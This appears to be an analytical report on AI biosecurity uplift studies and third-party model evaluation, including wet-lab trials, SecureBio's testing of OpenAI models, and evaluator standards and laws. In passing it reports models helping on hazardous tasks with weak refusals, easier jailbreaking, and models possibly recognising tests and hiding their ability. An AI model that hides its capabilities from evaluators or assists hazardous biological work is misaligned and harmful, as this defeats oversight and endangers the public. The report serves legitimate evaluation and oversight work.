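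Participants attempted five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive and growing, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an RNA sample. Together, the tasks model making a virus from its genetic sequence, but Active Site chose materials that couldn't be combined into anything dangerous. The tasks with cells, DNA and the virus were the core of the trial. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked.

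Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, completing all three core tasks, before the trial began. They registered the full statistical plan later, but before they knew who was in which group. Participants submitted samples under coded names, so the scientists who judged them didn't know the groups either. After the trial, but still before learning the groups, the researchers cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original threshold, because they had supplied too little DNA for participants to reach that threshold. They couldn't have used this change to favour one group, but it did affect how many people counted as successful.

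The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum paid for the trial. The Forum, which represents AI developers, had one seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say that they consulted funders on parts of the design but that funders had no authority over it.

### Four completions against five

In the AI group, four of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of 76 controls (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

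The numbers are so small that two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

The results for single tasks involve more successes, and most of them lean the other way.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
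|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Joining DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

The strongest sign of uplift is in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded more often and about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (80% against 62.5%) and significant (p = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks this way without correcting for the number of tests. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, which neither result would meet.

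The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, but the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a small early lead can show up at every later step. A separate analysis of how far people got on each task, excluding the liquid-measuring one, put the probability that AI helped at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

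After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence in a Bayesian model that treats the five tasks as related examples of laboratory work and allows for differences in skill between people. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% chance of some benefit. The upper limit matches the main result's only by coincidence, because the two limits are for different quantities.

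The 1.42 figure is for a single task, and an attacker would have to complete several. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9 (1.42³). But the modelled estimate for the three core tasks together is only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

Success on the tasks was far from independent. Only people who had succeeded at growing cells could try to produce the virus, so the 12% of controls who produced it had done two of the three core tasks. If their chance of joining the DNA had been the same as everyone else's, 2.2% of controls would have completed all three (0.118 × 0.184). The real figure was three times as high, so a few people were good at all three tasks. Threat assessors need to know about those few, and can learn little about them from an average across all participants.

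### What so few completions could detect

Active Site planned its trial around pilot work suggesting that 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference 90% of the time. But far fewer people than expected completed the DNA and virus tasks.

The controls had five successes, so the AI group would have needed at least 13 for a significant result (a success rate of 17%, or 2.6 times the controls' rate). Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%).

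Before the result was known, biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 percentage points. The 95% interval for the actual difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9, so a gain of 15 points is very unlikely. But the forecast also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the interval for the ratio. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI had not turned a large share of novices into competent virus-makers by mid-2025, but weak evidence that it had not doubled a small chance of success.

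A trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would need about 350 people in each group. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the original trial, put its cost at $1.9 million in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). That is about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, 700 participants would cost about $8.7 million, though the real figure would probably be lower because Righetti says most of the costs are fixed.

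Researchers could instead give people more time or choose an easier task, because a moderate relative gain is easier to detect when more of the control group succeeds. In the cell task, a ratio of only 1.25 came close to statistical significance with the same 153 people.

### Choosing the wrong pieces of DNA

Joining DNA was the only task on which the AI group did worse. The first step, which needs no manual skill, was to pick the right pieces from a set of 17 and choose a suitable method for joining them. Hong and colleagues recorded that 60 people in the AI group asked for materials and 56 of them asked for the right ones, but only 12 succeeded at the task. Judging by these figures, most people knew what to do but couldn't carry it out by hand.

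In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, went back to the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reports that many of the 56 participants had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used a combination that couldn't work and another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method, which leaves 25 who could have succeeded.

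| Outcome of the DNA task in the AI group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never asked for materials | 17 | 22% |
| Used the wrong pieces or method | 31 | 40% |
| Had a workable plan but didn't succeed | 17 | 22% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 16% |

The success rate at the hands-on step is 21% (12 of 56) or 41% (12 of 29), depending on which group is the denominator. At the higher figure, the manual work looks like much less of an obstacle, and planning seems to explain more of the failures.

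Rodriguez and colleagues say the rate "could be as high as 41%", and they are right to be cautious. The 29 people who got the plan right were probably more careful or more able than the 31 who got it wrong, and nobody knows how the 31 would have done with a correct plan. If none of them could have managed the manual work, the success rate among all 60 would have been 20%. If they had been half as good at it as the 29, the rate would have been about 31%. It would have been 41% only if they had been equally good.

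The count also uses each person's last attempt. Someone might have started with a workable plan, failed because of clumsy technique, wrongly blamed the plan and switched to a worse one. The reanalysis would count that person as a planning failure, making the manual work look easier than it was. Even without these problems, the sample is small, and the 95% interval for 12 out of 29 is about 26% to 59%.

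These figures cover only the AI group. Readers would need the same count for the controls, 18% of whom completed the task without any AI, to tell whether the models misled people more often than web pages did. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group made its first request for materials sooner than the controls but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate.

### Would newer models have helped?

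Rodriguez and colleagues compared advice from mid-2025 models with advice from 2026 models. The older models made several serious mistakes that the newer ones did not, and handled badly written prompts much worse. Novices write many bad prompts, so handling them better may matter as much as avoiding those mistakes. The researchers expect that future trials could find greater uplift.

That is a reasonable prediction, but the comparison tests only the advice. The trial's numbers allow a rough estimate of how far better advice on the DNA task could have changed the main result. In the AI group, 14 people produced the virus, so they had completed two core tasks and needed only the DNA task for all three. Four of them completed it. If perfect advice had given the other ten a 41% chance, about four more would have finished, for a total of eight out of 77, or 10%. That would double the group's success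 rate but still fall well short of the 13 successes needed for significance.

So a trial of the same size might miss the improvement even if the newer models gave perfect advice on the DNA task. This calculation leaves out any help the newer models could give with the other tasks or in getting more people started.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran a much smaller study with ten of its own employees, none of whom had worked in a wet lab. Five could use ChatGPT with the o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). Participants had to get harmless bacteria to take up a supplied piece of DNA and produce a precursor of insulin. The task took about three days, and they had two attempts.

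| Result | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

According to the paper's text, one more control succeeded on the second attempt, but its table of individual results lists two who finished. The final test found no product from one of them, which may explain the mismatch. Judged by that test, the comparison is two successes against three.

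With five people in each group, a one-sided test at the usual 5% level can't give a significant result unless the groups differ by at least four successes. Even if ChatGPT made no difference, the group using it would do at least as well as it did on the final test half the time, given five successes across both groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues say their results are consistent with uplift but the study was too small to establish it. A specialist also helped anyone who got stuck. An isolated attacker wouldn't have that help, so both groups probably succeeded more often than such an attacker would.

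The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the study. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which many found distracting. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but some users complained that its long answers slowed them down. A question-and-answer benchmark would miss both problems unless somebody wrote questions about the equipment in that room.

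Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend splitting a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. In Active Site's trial, people who couldn't keep cells alive could not attempt the virus work, so nobody knows whether AI would have helped them with it. Segments would show this, but would make the trial less like a real project.

They also want a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because researchers can't detect uplift if most controls succeed anyway. But very few controls succeeded in Active Site's trial, which is partly why its main result was too imprecise to settle much. Romero-Severson and colleagues would accept this imprecision, since they think uplift studies should describe how people use AI and give up on formal significance tests. Such a study could help a developer find out which advice misleads people, but a regulator couldn't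 use it to determine whether 5% or 15% of novices could succeed.

### Tacit knowledge, bad advice or a weak trial

People who consider laboratory skill the main barrier saw Active Site's result as confirmation. Models had beaten experts on written virology questions, yet novices who used them did no better overall in the laboratory than novices who didn't. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because video can teach sterile technique better than text. Of the 29 people who had a workable plan for the DNA task, 17 didn't succeed.

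The results for growing cells fit poorly with the view that tacit knowledge was the main reason models didn't help. Keeping cells healthy takes clean technique and an eye for how they should look, which people usually learn from a mentor, so on this view models should have been least useful for this task. Instead, it showed the clearest sign of help from AI, and 55% of controls managed it with neither a mentor nor AI.

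Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in the SecureBio article *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that tacit knowledge covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a whole procedure in weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. In their view, some dangerous outcomes require only the easier skills, so inexperience is a weak defence.

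Active Site's results support them on the basic techniques, since more than half the controls learned to grow cells within eight weeks. Their other evidence is less convincing. They point to the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and to the thousands of students who enter an international biological engineering competition. Those students mostly have teachers, working equipment and classmates to ask. Their success shows that many people can learn these skills with support, but not that they could learn them alone and in secret.

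Bad advice clearly contributed too. Hong and colleagues report that the models frequently generated incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the reanalysis found more failures in planning than failures despite a workable plan. Participants may also have used the models badly. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though doing so is an obvious way to ask whether cells look healthy.

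Heavier users of AI were not clearly more successful at growing cells, but more practice with the models might still have helped. People who are struggling tend to ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit. A trial could test this by randomly giving some of the AI group much more training.

These explanations could all be partly true, and the trial was too small to show how much each contributed. Evidence from the DNA task suggests that bad advice was the largest single cause of failure there, but the virus task may have been hard for other reasons. The cause affects how long the result stays relevant, because developers can correct wrong advice in the next model, as they seem to have done. If manual skill were the main barrier, the 2025 result would be a better guide to later models.

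### How far the laboratory resembles the threat

A wet-lab trial is still a proxy task. The virus in Active Site's trial can't replicate on its own and is generally easier to build than influenza, so success with it doesn't show that someone could make a dangerous virus. Participants also never had to combine the tasks into one project. They started the DNA task with ready-made pieces and received the DNA they needed for the virus task, so neither task depended on their earlier work.

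These simplifications don't all push the estimate in the same direction.

| Feature of Active Site's trial | Likely effect, compared with a real attempt |
|---|---|
| Equipped laboratory and supplied materials | More people succeed; any help from AI with obtaining them goes unmeasured |
| Easier, harmless virus | More people succeed; effect on uplift unclear |
| 156 hours, with no study at home | Fewer people succeed |
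| No contact with other people | Fewer people succeed; AI may seem more valuable because nobody else can give advice |
| Safety classifiers switched off | Uplift is higher than for an ordinary user |
| General chatbots, with no specialised biology tools | Uplift is lower than for someone with better tools |

A reader therefore can't call the result an upper or lower limit on the danger, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. The difference between the groups is more reliable than either success rate because both groups worked under the same conditions, but it could also change under other conditions.

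Both trials tested only novices, so they provide almost no evidence about OpenAI's Critical threshold or Anthropic's CB-2, which concern experienced people making something new. Novices often can't tell when a model is wrong. Someone with a few years of training might have noticed that the suggested pieces of DNA didn't fit together, ignored that advice and still benefited from the rest. A model could therefore give experts substantial uplift even if a trial with novices finds none.

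A trial with experts would be harder to run. Righetti points out that expert teams are difficult to recruit, that success is hard to define when the goal is something new, and that such work needs more oversight. Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners do. Researchers could reduce the effect of those differences by having each expert work both with and without AI, in random order.

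### Results about last year's models

Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results six months later. The AI group got access to GPT-5 two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, after it had done most of its work. By the time the results came out, developers were selling more capable models. OpenAI has kept its High rating for later models while saying that wet-lab studies might change it. A null result for o3 and its contemporaries couldn't settle whether GPT-5.6 warrants that rating.

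No developer or government seems to have published a comparable trial since. Hong and colleagues cite a few earlier hands-on studies, including work by Anthropic and the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but describe such studies as pilots that had ten or fewer participants, were short, or both. Readers should also check that a "wet-lab" result involves people in a laboratory. OpenAI's BioBasicsBench, for example, tests AI agents on data that others have already collected.

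Righetti thinks the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of people who can run them. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year. Its cost was comparable to that of some benchmarks. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench about $2.9 million. Benchmarks are cheaper to rerun, but that advantage shrinks if models outscore the experts within months.

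Righetti proposes running a large trial about every six months and using benchmarks to judge the models released in between. If a trial then found substantial uplift, developers could strengthen the safeguards on models already in use. They would need to prepare those safeguards in advance, since building and testing them also takes months. The plan wouldn't work for open-weight models, because developers can't recall them.

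## Checking who ran the tests and on what terms

Active Site's laboratory trial is unusual because no AI developer ran it. Most results in a system card come from the company that built the model and is about to sell it. Readers therefore need to know which results outsiders checked and whether those outsiders were free to publish what they found.

### What a developer controls

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers largely decide what to assess, who tests it, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret the results. In biosecurity, a developer also sets its own indicative thresholds, decides how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities and picks the release date, which limits how long anyone else has to test.

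These choices can bias a result even when each is reasonable. Suppose a company could run a test in five equally sensible ways, and the scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If it reported only the lowest score, it would understate the model's ability by about 3.5 points on average. That could decide a close result, since GPT-5.6 Terra passed OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test by only about four points. On that test, however, OpenAI compared the more worrying of two scores with its threshold, which biases the result in the opposite direction.

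Developers are still best placed to do much of the testing. They have the model first, and OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, when outsiders may not have seen it. They can remove a model's refusals or train it further. They also have far more computing power than a nonprofit. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI set aside more than 700,000 hours of graphics processor time (about 80 years on a single processor) for automated searches for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards.

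### Telling bias from error

An error, such as a bug in the scoring program, could push a score either way. Bias pushes results in one direction, whether or not anyone intends it. The two need different safeguards, and neither kind fixes a test that measures the wrong thing.

| Problem | Would rerunning the same test reveal it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the scoring program | Usually, if the second tester uses different software | Reading the transcripts |
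| Unlucky run | Yes | Averaging more runs |
| Reporting only the most flattering set-up | Partly | A plan written before testing |
| Leaving out a test with a worrying result | No | Letting an outsider see every test the developer ran |
| Choosing the threshold after seeing the score | No | Publishing the threshold first |
| Test of the wrong skill | No | Comparing scores with results in a laboratory |

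Kalkar and colleagues recommend that before outside evaluators start, they write down the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they need. Their reports should separate planned tests from later exploration. A developer could do the same for its own tests with little extra effort.

A company that would have to halt development if its model reached the Critical threshold has a reason to hope for low scores. Outside evaluators can be biased too. For example, a nonprofit whose grants depend on concern about biological risk has a reason to hope for alarming results. Kalkar and colleagues cite work saying that evaluators and developers' staff often know each other and share "similar schools of thought" about AI risk. If so, an outsider may overlook the same flaw as the developer.

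### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

The clearest recent example of outside testing in biology is SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, which led OpenAI to change the model before release.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 26 | SecureBio gets access |
| October 30 | SecureBio sends OpenAI preliminary findings |
| November 6 | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| November 13 | SecureBio delivers its final report |
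| November 17 | OpenAI releases the model |
| December 2 | SecureBio publishes a summary and its full technical report |

SecureBio had 18 days between first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its final report, compared with one week of access to GPT-5.5 in April. That is enough time for question sets and agent tasks, but not for a trial like Active Site's, which ran for eight weeks. Pre-release testing on this schedule can't produce the wet-lab evidence that OpenAI says might change its High rating. Customers had been using the model for 15 days before the public could read SecureBio's own account.

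SecureBio received several variants of the same model. One had its outer biological filters switched off but kept the refusals learned in training. Another was railfree, and others had the full safeguards planned for public release. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full ability, but SecureBio chose the methods. This division of labour is sensible because the developer knows how to get the best from its model and the outsider has less reason to choose a flattering test.

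On a hazardous task for AI agents, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request even with their outer filters off, but the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. In some cases it replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio thought this could reduce the direct risk, but warned that the same help might work with a dangerous input. After SecureBio's interim report, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request with the filters off.

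The variants with full safeguards had refused the task every time because their outer filters blocked it. A tester with access only to the finished product would have seen a perfect refusal rate and missed the fault. The fault still mattered because an attacker might get past the filters, and OpenAI may switch them off for customers it trusts.

Anyone who sent ten of these requests to the early variant would almost certainly have noticed the fault, so the important thing was that somebody ran the test on that variant. SecureBio doesn't say in its account whether OpenAI had already found the problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists a related highlight from OpenAI's card: the company adjusted both new models' refusals after it saw them become easier to jailbreak. That could be the same problem or a separate one.

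The updated variant's perfect score also doesn't show how general the repair was. OpenAI knew which task had exposed the fault, and it could have corrected the model's behaviour on that kind of request without fixing similar ones. A perfect score on new tasks would be stronger evidence of a general repair. SecureBio generally makes narrow fixes harder by keeping some questions entirely private, giving developers only summary scores and forbidding them to train on its tests.

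The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments can confirm a developer's results, add independent methods or supply extra expertise. That expertise proved useful in SecureBio's earlier work on GPT-5.5, when three of its scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours questioning the model. In one exchange, they described a set of samples and a research aim, and the model proposed experiments that largely matched a then-unpublished study. OpenAI couldn't have made that comparison without access to the study.

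But 22 hours is very little compared with the time users will spend with a model after release. SecureBio acknowledged that it had not systematically tried to break GPT-5.5's safeguards and did not know whether a highly motivated user could get around them.

### When a developer and an outsider run the same test

OpenAI and SecureBio both ran SecureBio's virology test, VCT, on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 55.5% in OpenAI's run and 53.5% in SecureBio's strongest configuration. Their results for GPT-5.5 were similarly close, at 53.7% and 52.0%.

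OpenAI's score was about two points higher both times. SecureBio gives a margin of only 0.3 points for its GPT-5.5 score, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the gap. The two may have used different sets of questions, since OpenAI counts 350 and SecureBio counts 322. If OpenAI used SecureBio's 322 questions plus 28 others, Sol would have had to get nearly 80% of the extra ones right to account for the whole difference. Differences in software or thinking time could also have contributed. Both scores are still far above OpenAI's threshold of 31%.

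This agreement is good evidence that OpenAI ran the test properly and reported the score honestly. A serious scoring bug or a badly chosen prompt would probably have produced a larger gap. But the agreement can't show that VCT measures the ability to cause harm, because both testers used SecureBio's questions and its preferred scoring rule.

Kalkar and colleagues make the same distinction between whether an evaluator can apply a method properly and whether the method supports the conclusion. They point to drug testing, where US regulators ask for data showing that a laboratory procedure suits its purpose. Biosecurity tests have no equivalent yet. NTI (2026), which runs an international working group on biosecurity evaluations, says the evaluations can support conclusions about a model's ability, its safeguards or human uplift, but none directly measures biological risk.

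The agreement also covers only a small part of OpenAI's evidence. Its July card lists seven biological tests with indicative thresholds but gives an outsider's score for only one, VCT. Readers must rely on OpenAI's own report of the other six results, including all three that support the verdict that GPT-5.6 wasn't Critical. SecureBio's other tests cover some of the same abilities, but they can't confirm that OpenAI ran its own tests correctly.

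Agreement between different tests can be more informative. SecureBio found no clear jump in ability from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, which did slightly better on two of its virology tests and worse on tests of molecular biology and rare biological knowledge. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's card similarly, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring slightly lower on the tests for High capability and slightly higher overall on those for Critical. Apart from VCT, SecureBio and OpenAI used largely different questions, so a flaw in one set is unlikely to explain both results.

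The developer and an outside evaluator could both be wrong if the model recognised their tests and hid its ability. OpenAI reported more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz worries that this affected the biology scores.

### What AEF-1 asks of evaluators

SecureBio aims to follow AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI. AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, December 2025 version) covers the terms on which evaluators work, but an evaluator could meet all its conditions and still use a poor test.

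SecureBio helped to write the standard, and it lists its own commitments under AEF-1's main headings.

| Area | SecureBio's commitments |
|---|---|
| Access | Request versions close to the public release and versions without safeguards; say publicly if access was inadequate |
| Conflicts of interest | Disclose any payment; refuse money that depends on the results |
| Independence | Choose the methods; control the analysis and wording of its public reports |
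| Openness | Disclose the tests, settings, model versions and dates of access |
| Sensitive information | Withhold hazardous details and protected intellectual property; say whether this affects the conclusions |

Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't have a result removed for being unfavourable. SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement where disclosure is appropriate, so that readers don't have to rely on the developer's summary.

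OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's GPT-5.6 assessment included the conclusion about substantial uplift but omitted the finding that, without its outer filters, the model occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its answers. SecureBio reported that finding in its own account. OpenAI may have omitted it only to keep the summary short, but people who read only the summary would not have learned of it.

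The arrangement's weakness is that SecureBio judges its own compliance. Its full report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a review of its own work against AEF-1, which is more than most evaluators offer. Its staff also helped to write *STREAM (ChemBio)*, so one small organisation has helped to set the standards for both testing and reporting. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a separate body should approve evaluators and inspect a sample of their work, as US regulators do with firms that audit public companies.

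### Payment and access

Critics of paid evaluations often compare them with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating could go to another agency. Investors relied on ratings that had become too generous. Kalkar and colleagues fear that AI companies could shop around for lenient evaluators in the same way.

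SecureBio replies that it asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, accepts no money for others, and discloses which applies. It also says that no developer has organisational or financial control over its work. A multi-year grant from the funder Coefficient Giving makes it less dependent on fees. These are real differences from a rating agency that profits from the companies it rates, but an evaluator that only covers its costs may still want to be invited back.

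Refusing payment wouldn't remove that pressure, because SecureBio can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. It mentions proposals for a legal "safe harbour" to protect them. When SecureBio published its findings on GPT-5.6, it thanked OpenAI "for the opportunity" to test the model, which is ordinary politeness but also reflects OpenAI's control over access.

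There is some evidence that SecureBio can criticise OpenAI without losing access. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. OpenAI still gave SecureBio early access to later models. But readers can't tell which evaluators OpenAI didn't invite, or whether anyone softened a finding to protect the relationship.

Donations are one alternative to fees, but Tech Policy Press published an argument that they are too unpredictable to support the field, along with a proposal for AI companies to pay into a shared fund. Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory and have an independent administrator choose the evaluator, so companies couldn't shop around for one. In biosecurity, though, the administrator might have few evaluators to choose from, and some would probably have worked with the developer before.

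### Working inside the company

An outsider who tests a model over a remote connection can't see which results the developer left out. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose that evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to what its own employees have. METR ran the first assessment of this kind in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks testing some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

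Charnock and colleagues focus on the risks from companies' own use of AI, but similar access could help with biology evaluations. An evaluator working on site could read the hazardous questions without taking copies away and compare the published results with the full list of tests. Under their proposal, the evaluator would control the wording of the public report. The developer could remove narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluator would say whether the removals affected the conclusions.

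The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting such evaluators in September 2026. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions have already arisen over what the evaluators can publish. An evaluator with excellent access and no right to publish could help the company improve its tests, but the public would still have to trust the company's account.

### Government testing

Government institutes depend on a developer's cooperation, even though they don't need its fees. The UK AI Security Institute and the US body that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covered biology in their joint 2024 report on OpenAI's o1. Later system cards don't always include government findings on biology. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists work by the UK institute on cyberattacks, alignment, monitoring and safeguards, but for biological abilities it names only one outside organisation,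 SecureBio. Readers can't tell from the card whether the UK institute also tested those abilities and kept the results private.

UK AISI has good reasons to publish less about biology than about cyberattacks. It has highlighted Canadian guidance that recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold sensitive chemical and biological datasets. An institute following this guidance could still report which model it tested, for how long and with which safeguards switched off.

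In the United States, CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to Tech Policy Press. The Trump administration also created a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, but told a handful of companies that it would not publish the framework, Semafor reported. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September 2026 more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release it. TNW reports that an earlier plan for a mandatory 90-day review became a voluntary 30-day window.

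Without the framework, a statement that the US government reviewed a model doesn't show whether the review included biological tests or what result would have caused concern.

### What the law requires

The strongest current requirement for outside testing is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that choose to sign its safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate those models, with some exceptions. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission run its own evaluations. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules from the spring that would give the Commission access to a model's weights and to everything the developer's own employees can use. With that access, the Commission could prepare variants without safeguards itself instead of relying on the developer to supply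 them.

California relies mainly on disclosure. Its 2025 law SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also say how much outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. They can remove material to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why. A biosecurity reviewer can use that explanation to look for omissions that neither reason justifies.

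A second Californian law, SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets evaluators apply for official state recognition. Applicants have to show expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues point out that developers don't have to hire these evaluators, so the law may make it easier to identify a qualified outsider without making outside testing more common.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

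Illinois goes further than either state. From 2028, its law SB 315 will require large developers to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must check whether the company complied with the law, including its duty to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The audit could reveal that a company skipped a biological test it had promised to run. But a company could pass with tests that provide little evidence of whether its model would help someone make a weapon.
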